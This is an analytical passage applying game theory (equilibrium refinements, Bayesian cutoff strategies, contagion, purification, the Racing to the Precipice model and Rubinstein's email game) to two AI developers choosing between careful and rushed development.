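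The test uses strictness, one of the most severe refinements. An equilibrium is near strict if it is the limit of strict equilibria in games that converge to the given one. Mutual rushing at θ = 8 is near strict because it is a strict equilibrium at θ = 7.9, 7.99, 7.999 and so on. Near strictness is a reason not to reject an equilibrium, but it is not a prediction that players will choose it. At θ = 5 both pure equilibria are near strict.

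The result depends on which games count as close. Fudenberg and colleagues begin by allowing small changes to any payoff in the table of a simultaneous game. Every pure Nash equilibrium is then near strict, because adding a tiny bonus for each player at the equilibrium outcome makes it strict. The analyst therefore cannot reject any pure equilibrium of the two-developer game at any θ. The general result did not surprise Fudenberg and colleagues, since every Nash equilibrium of most simultaneous games already passes the standard refinements, and theorists created refinements mainly for games in which players move in turn.

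Two sequential versions of the two-developer game at θ = 6 illustrate this case. In the first, developer A moves first and B sees A's choice. If A rushes, B rushes too and both get 4.5. If A takes care, B can choose Careful, which gives both 10, or Rush, which gives B 9 and A 4. Mutual care is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, B plans to rush whatever A does, so A rushes. B's plan is an empty threat, because rushing after A takes care would give B 9 instead of 10. But since A rushes, B never has to carry out the threat. Subgame perfection, which Selten set out to improve on in 1975, rules out this equilibrium.

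Suppose the payoffs at the end of each path are common knowledge between the developers, but the analyst is slightly unsure of them. The analyst can still reject the threat, because it is not near strict under this kind of doubt. When A rushes, B's payoff does not depend on what it had planned, and small changes to the payoffs do not alter that. But Fudenberg and colleagues found no simple description of the equilibria that pass this version of the test. Some games with sensible equilibria have none that pass, because a plan that never comes into play cannot be strictly better than another.

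### Small doubts that grow after a surprise

The developers may also be unsure of each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues represent this with elaborations, Bayesian games in which chance selects one of several versions of the original game. The versions have the same moves but may have very different payoffs. An elaboration is close to the original game if chance is very likely to select a version whose payoffs are close to the original ones.

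They also require a fixed bound on the payoffs in the rare versions. Without one, a very unlikely version could outweigh all the others. For instance, if a developer did not know its own safety value, a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was 10,000 would add about 10 to the expected value, more than enough to make care dominant. Estimates of the harm from losing control of AI can easily involve a small probability of a very large loss, and an analyst who accepts such estimates cannot treat the doubt as small.

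In the most permissive class, one developer may know something about another's payoffs that the other does not. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that B would do better by rushing after A takes care, and only A learns whether this is so. Suppose also that A has its own reasons to take care in this rare case but rushes in the ordinary case. If A takes care, B will conclude that the rare case has occurred and will rush. A is therefore right to rush in the ordinary case, where it gets 4.5 by rushing and would get only 4 by taking care. B's threat to rush is now part of a strict equilibrium, and it stays so however unlikely the rare case becomes, because B will still be certain of the rare case after seeing A take care.

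Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the same can happen for every pure Nash equilibrium of every finite game. An analyst who allows such doubts therefore cannot reject any of these equilibria.

In many cases this concedes too much, because a developer usually knows its own payoffs at least as well as its rivals do. If each player's extra information concerns only its own payoffs, B knows that if A takes care, B gets 10 by also taking care and 9 by rushing. Nothing that A's move reveals about A can change this, so the analyst can again reject the threat.

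Other suspect equilibria still survive. In the second sequential game, A can rush at once, which gives both 4.5, or announce a pause. B then either rushes, which gives B 9 and A 4, or joins. If B joins, A can keep the pause, which gives both 10, or break it, which gives A 9 and B 4. An ordinary A would keep it, so B ought to join. But there is also an equilibrium in which A rushes at once and B would answer a pause by rushing. Suppose a rare type of A announces pauses only to break them. Since an ordinary A never pauses in this equilibrium, B takes any pause as a trick. B expects 4 from joining and 9 from rushing, so it rushes. If there is also a small chance that B is a type that always joins, the deceptive type of A strictly prefers to announce a pause.

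When doubts concern only players' own payoffs and are independent across players, the surviving equilibria are those that Fudenberg and colleagues call quasi-perfect. Each player's whole plan must be a strict best response to some pattern of vanishingly rare mistakes by the others, if necessary after arbitrarily small changes in the payoffs. One player's mistakes at different moves may be related. For example, in the pause game, an A that mistakenly pauses may also be likely to break the pause. Selten's definition for sequential games excludes such patterns because it treats every move as if a separate agent made it.

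Doubts about different players can also be correlated. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this might happen because two players went to the same school or learned game theory from similar teachers. AI developers also share former employees and investors. Correlation doesn't affect which equilibria survive when there are two players, but it can when there are three. In their example, a third player can protect itself by randomising as long as the other two act independently. After a surprising move, it may suspect that their actions are correlated, so that randomising no longer protects it, and it opts out. The expectation that it will opt out then supports an equilibrium that the analyst could have rejected if the doubts had been independent.

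The table below applies each notion of closeness to the examples. "B's threat" is B's plan to rush after A takes care, and "B's distrust" is B's plan to rush after A announces a pause.

| What the analyst allows for | Pure equilibria that survive | Rush-Rush at θ = 8 | B's threat | B's distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors anywhere in the table of plans and payoffs | All | Survives | Survives | Survives |
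| Small errors in the payoffs at the end of each path, which the players know | No simple rule | Survives | Rejected | Rejected |
| Rare large differences, about which a rival may know more than the player concerned | All | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Rare large differences, each known to the player concerned, independent across players | Quasi-perfect | Survives | Rejected | Survives |
| The same, but related across players | Quasi-perfect, with related mistakes by different players | Survives | Rejected | Survives |

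None of the notions of closeness in the table supports rejecting mutual rushing at θ = 8. Whether the sequential plans should be rejected depends on what the developers might know about each other, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

### One round of weak dominance

All these results concern equilibria, in which each developer correctly expects what the others will do. Rivals with no history of a coordinated slowdown may not expect this correctly. In *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) ask what an analyst can predict without assuming equilibrium, if the players' rationality is common knowledge but they have small doubts about one another's payoffs.

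Dekel and Fudenberg show that when players have doubts about payoffs, rationality justifies only one round of removing weakly dominated actions, followed by as many rounds as necessary of removing strictly dominated ones. Without those doubts, one might remove weakly dominated actions round after round, as Kohlberg and Mertens recommended.

In the three-action game, full iteration leaves mutual care as the only prediction, whereas Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure leaves both Careful and Rush. Both procedures first remove Reckless, which earns at least 1 less than Rush whatever the rival does. Full iteration then removes Rush as well, because once Reckless is gone, Rush ties with Careful against a rushing rival and does worse against a careful one. This second step requires a developer to be certain that its rival will not be Reckless. Suppose it instead thinks there is one chance in a thousand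 that the rival has unusual payoffs and prefers recklessness. If it expects the rival to rush otherwise, Rush earns it 0.002 more than Careful, which is enough to make Rush the better choice because the two actions would otherwise tie.

The first round of elimination requires no knowledge of the rival. A cautious developer that knows its own payoffs and gives every action of its rival some positive probability will not choose a weakly dominated action. Later rounds depend on which actions the developer believes its rival will avoid. A small doubt about the rival cannot reverse a strict preference, so these rounds can still eliminate strictly dominated actions.

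In the original two-action game at θ = 8, the first round of deletion eliminates Rush. Whether this is legitimate depends on what "small doubts" means. Dekel and Fudenberg say that games converge strongly if almost all types have exactly the original payoffs, and weakly if almost all types have almost the original payoffs. Under strong convergence, almost every developer has a θ of exactly 8, so ordinary developers will not rush. Under weak convergence, some may have a θ of 7.99, so Rush is not eliminated. Dekel and Fudenberg consider weak convergence more natural for testing whether a refinement is robust. They think strong convergence suits the question of how players should revise their beliefs about payoffs after a surprise. They also restate the result of Fudenberg and colleagues in these terms: a robust refinement can apply at most one round of weak dominance.

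Dropping the assumption of correct expectations has larger effects when the game repeats. At θ = 3 the two-developer game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers play it three times and add up their payoffs. Full iteration predicts Rush in every round, because neither developer should take care in the last round, so neither should in the second, and so neither should in the first. Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure stops after excluding care in the last round. They use the three-round prisoner's dilemma to show how rational players could depart from constant defection, and the same reasoning works with the payoffs here.

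Suppose the first developer might be an unusual type that takes care in the first two rounds, and in the third only if its rival took care in the second. If the second developer sees care in round one and thinks it more than 28 per cent likely that it faces this type, it should take care in round two, hoping to exploit the first developer's care in round three. An ordinary first developer might therefore imitate this type by taking care in round one, which would lose it 1.25, and then gain 3.75 in round two by rushing against a careful rival.

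Both developers are rational, but their expectations conflict. If ordinary developers often faked care, seeing care in round one would reveal little, and the second developer would have no reason to respond. Nash equilibrium requires the expectations to agree, so ordinary developers rush in nearly every case when the unusual type is rare. An analyst who predicts constant rushing from the payoffs is assuming that the developers' expectations agree as well as that they are rational.

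### What can justify a refinement

Refinements are most secure when they depend on the rules of the game. In the first sequential game, B loses nothing by making its threat, because if A rushes, B never gets to carry it out. The analyst can tell this from the order of moves, without measuring anything. If B also knows its own payoffs and clearly prefers to be careful when A is careful, the analyst can reject the threat despite any uncertainty about A.

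Structure can also produce ties in simultaneous games. Suppose that one rushing developer would make disaster certain and that disaster would reduce everyone's payoff to zero. A developer would then get zero against a rushing rival whatever it did. Against a careful rival, it would get 4 + θ from care and zero from rushing. Rush would therefore be weakly dominated at every positive θ, so a refinement that excludes weakly dominated strategies would rule out mutual rushing even if θ were measured with error.

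The analyst would still have to trust the assumption that disaster leaves a developer with nothing. If rushing earned a developer profits of 0.1 before the disaster, mutual rushing would be a strict equilibrium, but at θ = 6 a developer would prefer to rush only if it were more than 99 per cent sure that its rival was rushing. The formal refinements do not distinguish this fragile strict equilibrium from mutual rushing at θ = 5 in the original game, where the threshold is only 40 per cent.

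Another defence appeals to caution. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) characterise refinements such as perfection using ranked beliefs. A player has a primary theory of what the others will do and a secondary theory, infinitely less likely, which matters only when the first leaves a tie. At θ = 8, a developer whose primary theory is that its rival will rush is indifferent, so the secondary theory that the rival will take care breaks the tie in favour of taking care. The developer therefore has a reason to take care without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. That reason disappears at θ = 7.99 because Rush is better by 0.0025 under the primary theory, and an infinitely less likely alternative can't make up the difference.

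David Kreps, one of the three authors of the 1988 test, asked for more. As Kajii and Morris report, he and others objected that the classical refinements did not explain the trembles on which they relied. The analyst should instead build a "complete" theory, in which apparent mistakes have causes within the model. Kajii and Morris do this with two kinds of type. Standard types have the original payoffs, and committed types have a dominant reason to choose one particular action. What looks like a mistake by a standard rival is then the deliberate choice of a committed one. They show that the perfect equilibria are exactly those that some such theory can justify when types are independent and every committed type has a positive, shrinking probability. (Their separate notion of robust equilibrium demands survival in all nearby elaborations, which even a strict equilibrium can fail.)

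In the two-developer game, a rival with θ = 9 is committed to care. If such a rival appears with any positive probability, a developer with θ = 8 should not rush, as perfection requires. But Kajii and Morris deliberately exclude standard types that are slightly unsure of their own payoffs, and give all standard types exactly the payoffs in the table. Their theory therefore allows rare, large differences between developers but not common, small ones. For an AI company, the small differences are harder to rule out. An analyst who accepts that a rival might have θ = 9 has little reason to assume that all the others have exactly 8 rather than 7.99.

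A complete theory can still give useful answers if its probabilities do not shrink to zero. Suppose a fraction ε of possible rivals have θ = 9 and the rest share a lower value θ. If the ordinary rivals rush, an ordinary developer expects care with probability ε, and by the belief rule it should rush only while θ is below 8/(1 + ε). With ε at 1 per cent, mutual rushing among ordinary developers stops being an equilibrium at about θ = 7.92. With ε at 10 per cent, it stops at about 7.27. The boundary now moves gradually with ε, which the analyst has stated and can try to estimate, and the difference between 7.99 and 8 no longer matters. To exclude mutual rushing at θ = 5 this way, the analyst would have to believe that at least 60 per cent of possible rivals are committed to care.

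## Computing equilibrium when each developer's concern for safety is private

An analyst can find the equilibrium almost by inspection when a rival's concern for safety, θ, can take only two values. But θ could lie anywhere in a range, and perhaps only the developer knows its value. The usual solution for such a game is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a plan of action for every type of every player such that no type could raise its expected payoff by acting differently while the others follow their plans.

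### The cutoff calculation

The analyst must first choose a probability distribution for θ. Suppose each developer's θ is drawn independently and uniformly from 2 to 10, and both developers know this distribution. A quarter of the types lie below 4 and always rush, a quarter lie above 8 and always take care, and for the other half the best action depends on what the rival does.

The plan must be a cutoff strategy, in which a developer takes care if θ is at least some number t and otherwise rushes. For any probability p that the rival is careful, the net gain from taking care rises with θ. Because the draws are independent, a developer learns nothing about its rival's θ from its own, so p is the same for all its types. Therefore, if one type takes care, every type with a higher θ does too.

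A developer whose θ is exactly t must be indifferent between the two actions, so the belief rule gives t = 8/(1 + p). If the rival uses the same cutoff, p is the share of the range above t, or (10 − t)/8. Substituting this gives t(18 − t) = 64, whose solutions are 4.88 and 13.12. Only 4.88 lies within the range. Each developer therefore takes care when its θ is above about 4.88, which happens with probability 0.64.

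The analyst still has to check for equilibria that this equation misses. In equilibrium, the developers cannot both take care at every θ, because a developer with θ = 3 would rush even against a rival certain to be careful. They also cannot both rush at every θ, because a developer with θ = 9 would take care. If the developers used cutoffs t and u, these would have to satisfy t(18 − u) = 64 and u(18 − t) = 64, which together imply t = u. The equilibrium is therefore unique.

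In this case the prediction holds even if the developers do not start with correct expectations. A developer that knows only that its rival is rational puts the probability that the rival takes care between 0.25 and 0.75. It therefore takes care if its θ is above 6.4 and rushes if it is below 4.57. A rival that works this out expects care with a probability between 0.45 and 0.68, which leaves only values between 4.77 and 5.52 undecided. Further rounds of reasoning narrow this range toward 4.88. The developers must still agree about the distribution and about each other's rationality.

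### Wide and narrow doubt

Suppose instead that θ lies between 4.5 and 5.5, again with every value equally likely. The indifference condition becomes t(6.5 − t) = 8, and the solution within the range is about 4.85. At that cutoff, each developer takes care with probability 0.65. Both extreme plans are now equilibria as well, because every type lies between 4 and 8. Every type therefore takes care if it is certain the other developer will take care, and rushes if it is certain the other will rush. The game has three equilibria, just as it did when both developers knew that θ was 5.

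The middle equilibrium is unstable. If a developer expects its rival's cutoff to be 4.90 instead of 4.85, its own best cutoff is 5.00. The best reply to 5.00 is 5.33, and the best reply to 5.33 is to rush at every θ in the range. Starting from 4.80, repeated best replies lead to care at every θ. When θ ranges from 2 to 10, they converge to 4.88 from any starting point.

A general rise in concern for safety also affects the two cases differently. Moving the wide range up by 1, to between 3 and 11, raises the probability of care from 0.64 to 0.83. Two-thirds of the increase comes from developers whose θ has crossed the old cutoff, and the rest comes from each developer lowering its cutoff because it expects more care from its rival. Moving the narrow range up by 0.1 raises the middle cutoff to 5.00 and lowers the probability of care from 0.65 to 0.60. The randomising equilibrium had the same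 odd property when both developers knew θ.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, its forecast can be sensitive to the assumed range. If the wide range ran from 1 to 9 instead of 2 to 10, the probability of care would be 0.42 instead of 0.64, and nobody has data that could distinguish the two ranges. The developers may not agree on a range either. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) drops the assumption that players know the true distribution and lets them start with different subjective beliefs about it, which they revise as they learn.

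The width of the range matters mainly because a wide range includes types that would take care or rush regardless of what the rival did. The table gives the equilibria for several ranges, assuming every value in a range is equally likely.

| Range of θ | Equilibria | Probability that a developer takes care |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | One | 0.64 |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | Three | 1, 0.65 or 0 |
| 4 to 8 | Two | 1 or 0 |
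| 3.9 to 8.1 | One | 0.95 |
| 4 to 8.1 | One | 1 |
| 3.9 to 8 | Two | 0.95 or 0 |
| 2 to 7 | One | 0 |

Ranges of θ close to 4 to 8 are difficult for an analyst because the public record is consistent with every value between those limits. A chance of about 2 per cent that θ is above 8 is enough to eliminate universal rushing. The forecast therefore depends on whether such a developer exists, and the record contains almost no evidence about that.

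### How a few reckless types can make everyone rush

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies a game of this kind between two states, each deciding whether to build new weapons. Building has a cost cᵢ, the state's type, which only that state knows. A state that builds while its rival does not gains μ, and one that does not build while its rival does loses d, which is larger than any possible cost. Most types would prefer that neither side built, but a type with a cost below μ builds whatever its rival does. The cost can include moral and political considerations, so a type can represent a leader's attitude as well as a budget.

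Everybody builds in the only equilibrium if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of types with a cost below c. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It can hold even when types that always build are extremely rare, because those types make slightly less aggressive types build in self-defence, which makes the next types build, and so on.

The same thing can happen in the two-developer game. Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value from 3.99 to 4.99. The 1 per cent of types below 4 rush whatever they expect their rival to do, and the other 99 per cent would prefer to match a careful rival. But a type just above 4 takes care only if it is almost certain that its rival will, so a 1 per cent chance that the rival rushes is enough to make it rush too. Higher types rush in response, and the share that rushes grows from 1 per cent to 3,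 7, 16, 35, 86 and finally 100 per cent. This result is another knife-edge, because the contagion starts only if the range includes values below 4. If the range ran from 4.01 to 5.01, universal care would be an equilibrium again.

Rushing spreads to every type only if the share of types with a safety value below t exceeds 2 − 8/t for each t between 4 and the top of the range. At t = 5, for example, the share must exceed 0.4. A few reckless types therefore cause general rushing only if other types have slightly higher safety values. If 1 per cent of developers had θ = 3 and the rest lay between 4.5 and 5.5, rushing would not spread, because the types at 4.5 would need a 0.78 probability that the rival was careful, and that probability would be 0.99.

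For the same reason, the number of types can change a model's conclusion. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, which has only "greedy" states and "security seekers". Security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. In the two-developer game, if a rival has either θ = 3 or θ = 5, mutual care between developers with θ = 5 remains an equilibrium until the probability of the reckless type reaches 40 per cent. An analyst who reduces a continuous range of attitudes to "responsible" and "irresponsible" companies therefore rules out the contagion by assumption.

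Baliga and Sjöström also note that the contagion cannot occur if one side's preferences are common knowledge. In the example with a range of 3.99 to 4.99, suppose everybody learns that developer B has θ = 4.5. B will then take care only if the probability that A takes care is at least 0.78. If A expects B to take care, A takes care whenever its own θ is above 4, which has a probability of 99 per cent, so B should take care. Universal rushing is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

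### Purification

John Harsanyi used private payoffs in 1973 to answer an old objection to equilibria in which players randomise. Morris (2008), in *Purification*, describes two parts to the objection. People do not seem to randomise in practice, and a player who did would have no reason to choose exactly the probabilities that make the other players indifferent.

When both developers know that θ is 5, each takes care with probability 0.6 in the randomising equilibrium. Suppose instead that each developer's θ may differ slightly from 5 and only that developer knows by how much. In the middle equilibrium, each then follows a cutoff instead of randomising. If θ can differ by up to 0.5 in either direction, each takes care with probability 0.649. The probability falls to 0.607 when the maximum difference is 0.1, and to 0.601 when it is 0.01. It approaches 0.6 as the private differences disappear.

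Harsanyi's purification theorem generalises this. According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, almost all mixed equilibria are limits of equilibria in which each type chooses a definite action. A developer's behaviour looks random to its rival because the rival cannot see the small differences that determine it. The probability of 0.6 then describes the rival's uncertainty, and no developer needs to randomise.

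The theorem does not single out the mixed equilibrium, because universal care and universal rushing are also equilibria in each of these slightly uncertain games and also survive in the limit. An analyst therefore cannot use small, independent uncertainty about payoffs to predict which of the three will occur. Baliga and Sjöström explain that their own unique prediction requires more substantial uncertainty, and that uniqueness can also come from strongly correlated types, the basis of global games. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, do use Harsanyi's private shocks as a refinement, but for games with successive moves, where the difficulty is what a player should infer from an unexpected move.

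### Racing to the Precipice

In the best-known model of how information affects an AI race, teams have private information about their capability rather than their concern for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

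A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by reducing its safety slightly.

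Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the situation in AI research, since organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If all teams choose safety s and one of them lowers it by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en).

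In the second case, each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. A similar calculation gives a safety level that rises with x, because a team that is probably ahead can be more cautious. In the third case, all capabilities are public. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team could catch up by reducing its own safety to s − Δ, and would then get s − Δ by winning instead of (1 − e)s by losing. It gains nothing by doing this if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

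| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise this plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster.

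| Teams | Enmity e | μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

In all three cases, risk falls as μ rises and as enmity falls. More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. A winner then takes risks only if its capability is low, and the best of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the better of two.

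Surprisingly, ignorance of capabilities is always safest, so Armstrong and colleagues describe knowledge of them as an information hazard. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge at high μ, because a close second team is enough to make the leader reckless, whereas under private knowledge the leader is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When both enmity and μ are low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the third row of the table.

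Enmity is easier to change than the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a commitment by the winner to donate part of its profits. If every team valued those donations as much as its own victory, a promise to give away half would reduce an enmity of 1 to 0.5. With two teams, public capabilities and μ = 1, this would lower the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent, assuming that all the teams sign and the winner pays.

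### When the leader can lose

In that model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a chance of winning that rises gradually with the lead. Two states have capabilities between 0 and μ and choose safety levels as before. If state i leads state j by k in net performance (capability minus safety), its probability of winning is

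1/(1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning. At m = 6 it gives 95 per cent. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues with two teams.

When research is unpredictable, cutting corners gives states little advantage, so they are cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, a more decisive race, meaning one that depends less on luck, has a higher risk of disaster, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided almost entirely by luck. The risk is never higher when states know no one's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

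Disclosing both sides' capabilities has two opposing effects. The states may discover that they are far apart, so the laggard has little to gain from taking risks and the leader can be careful. Or they may discover that they are close, and both cut safety sharply to win. The second effect is strong only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. In an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The extra danger disappears in the limit of perfect decisiveness, where the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5 per cent for this example whether capabilities are private or public.

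Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented this race. The public launch of Sputnik had the opposite effect. It showed that the rivals were close, and the United States gave its delayed satellite programme new priority. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations, and each has other explanations.

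In the model, the loser's safety can also affect the risk of disaster, as it might if both sides ran dangerous tests. Each state then receives less of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. The two-developer game is similar because either developer can cause a disaster by rushing.

### Private capability and private concern for safety

The method used in these models also works for a game with private safety values. The analyst finds a strategy that increases with the private quantity, imposes an indifference condition, and averages the outcome over possible types. However, the conclusion that ignorance is safest does not carry over. The capability models have one equilibrium of the type analyzed under each information condition, while the two-developer game can have several, and information about θ changes how many there are.

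The comparison is easy when θ is equally likely to take any value from 2 to 10. If developers did not know even their own θ, each would act on the average, 6, because payoffs rise linearly with θ. Mutual care and mutual rushing would then both be equilibria. If both developers learned both values before choosing, three-quarters of pairs would have a single equilibrium. In the other quarter, both values would lie between 4 and 8, and there would be two strict equilibria.

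| What developers know about θ | Pure equilibria | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither value | Two | 100% or 25% |
| Their own value | One | 67% |
| Both values | One or two, depending on the pair | Between 52% and 70% |

As in the capability models, disclosure has two opposing effects, but for a different reason. It lets two moderately concerned developers recognise each other, which makes mutual care possible for all such pairs. But they also learn that the rival is not a type that always takes care, a possibility that had helped to rule out mutual rushing. Compared with private knowledge, disclosure makes disaster less likely only if at least 84 per cent of these pairs settle on care. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on which equilibrium developers choose, which is what the analyst was trying to predict, whereas in the capability models it depends on the size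 of the gap between the rivals.

A developer can also demonstrate its capability more easily than its concern for safety, θ. A state can show capability by launching a satellite, and a company can do so by releasing a model that others can test. But a developer with a low θ has an incentive to claim a high one.

Several models treat a preference as uncertain. Baliga and Sjöström make the inclination to arm private. *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2007) does the same with a "hostility parameter" and treats the other parameters as common knowledge. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) gives each player a private type that includes its skill, its motivation, and whether it is ethically good or bad. These three models concern conflict or security, not AI development. In Polborn's model, by contrast, players value winning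 differently but know one another's values.

Among the AI race models discussed here, an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues comes closest to a private θ. In it, each state's harm from a disaster, relative to the value of winning, is an independent random draw. They suggest that these differences may arise because democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. They do not say whether a state observes its rival's draw. On average, races are safer when states regard disaster as more harmful, and a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

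The two-developer game produces the same pattern. If the rival comes from a population with safety values spread evenly between 2 and 10, a developer with θ = 5 takes care, because it expects the rival to take care with probability 0.64 and needs that probability to be at least 0.6. If the values are instead spread between 2 and 7, and the rival knows that its opponent might come from the same population, then in the only equilibrium every type rushes, including the developer with θ = 5.

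## Testing an equilibrium against doubts about what rivals believe

At θ = 5, mutual care is a strict equilibrium, pays both developers more than mutual rushing and passes the standard refinements. It survives even if each developer independently has up to a 40 per cent chance of being a reckless type with θ = 3. Yet a doubt of only 1 per cent can rule out care if it affects what the developers believe about each other's beliefs. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a game in which two players exchange emails.

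### The email game

In a version adapted to the two-developer game, B has θ = 5 and both developers know it. A has θ = 5 with probability 99 per cent and θ = 3 with probability 1 per cent, and only A knows which. If A's value is 5, its computer sends B a message saying so. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends at the first loss. Each developer sees how many messages it has received and then chooses Careful or Rush.

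If A has θ = 3, it sends nothing and rushes. If B receives nothing, either A has θ = 3, which had a probability of 1 per cent, or A has θ = 5 and its message got lost, which had a probability of 0.99 per cent. B therefore thinks it 50.25 per cent likely that A has θ = 3 and is rushing. The probability that A takes care is then at most 49.75 per cent, less than the 60 per cent B needs, so B rushes.

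Now suppose A has θ = 5 but receives no confirmation. Either its message or B's reply got lost. A lost message is slightly more likely than a lost reply, because B replies only if the message arrives. A therefore thinks it 50.25 per cent likely that B received nothing and is rushing, so A rushes too.

If B receives one message but not another, it knows that A has θ = 5. But B also thinks it 50.25 per cent likely that its confirmation got lost, in which case A has no reply and rushes, so B rushes too. The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. On average 99 do, and by then each developer knows A's value, knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels. But each still thinks it slightly more likely than not that its rival is one message behind and will therefore rush, so neither developer ever takes care.

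The chain of reasoning fails at θ = 6. Suppose B has θ = 6 and A has either 6 or 3, with the same probabilities as before. A developer with θ = 6 will take care if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do so. If B receives no message, it still thinks A is 49.75 per cent likely to have θ = 6. So if A takes care when it has θ = 6, B will too, even without a message. A with θ = 6 knows this, so it takes care. In this equilibrium, both developers take care 99 per cent of the time.

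The damage at θ = 5 comes from the open-ended exchange of confirmations. If A sent one message and B never replied, an A with θ = 5 would be 99 per cent sure the message had arrived. Both developers could then take care whenever it arrived, which would happen 98 per cent of the time. If the exchange were capped at ten messages, they could take care only if all ten arrived, because a developer still waiting for a message would reason as before and rush. The probability of mutual care would be at most 90 per cent with ten messages and 36 per cent with a hundred.

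### Common p-belief and risk dominance

Dozens of levels of knowledge do not help the developers at θ = 5, so the number of levels is a poor measure of how close they are to common knowledge. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better measure in 1989. An event is p-believed if everybody gives it a probability of at least p. It is common p-belief if everybody p-believes it, everybody p-believes that everybody p-believes it, and so on.

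In the email game, when A has θ = 5, A is certain of it and B gives it a probability of at least 49.75 per cent, whatever messages have arrived. This event is therefore common p-belief for any p up to 0.4975, but it is never common p-belief for p = 0.5. If B receives no message, B does not believe the event strongly enough. If A receives no confirmation, A does not believe strongly enough that B believes it, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage.

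An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is a best response whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing theirs. The smallest p for which this holds depends on the payoffs. By the belief rule, mutual care is p-dominant when p is at least 8/θ − 1, and mutual rushing is p-dominant when p is at least 2 − 8/θ.

| θ | Belief that Careful needs | Belief that Rush needs | Risk-dominant action |
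|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Rush |
| 16/3 (about 5.33) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Careful |

If an equilibrium is p-dominant, the uncertain game has an equilibrium in which the players follow it whenever they have common p-belief that the payoffs are those in the table. Care needs common 1/3-belief at θ = 6, which the email exchange provides, but common 0.6-belief at θ = 5, which the exchange never provides.

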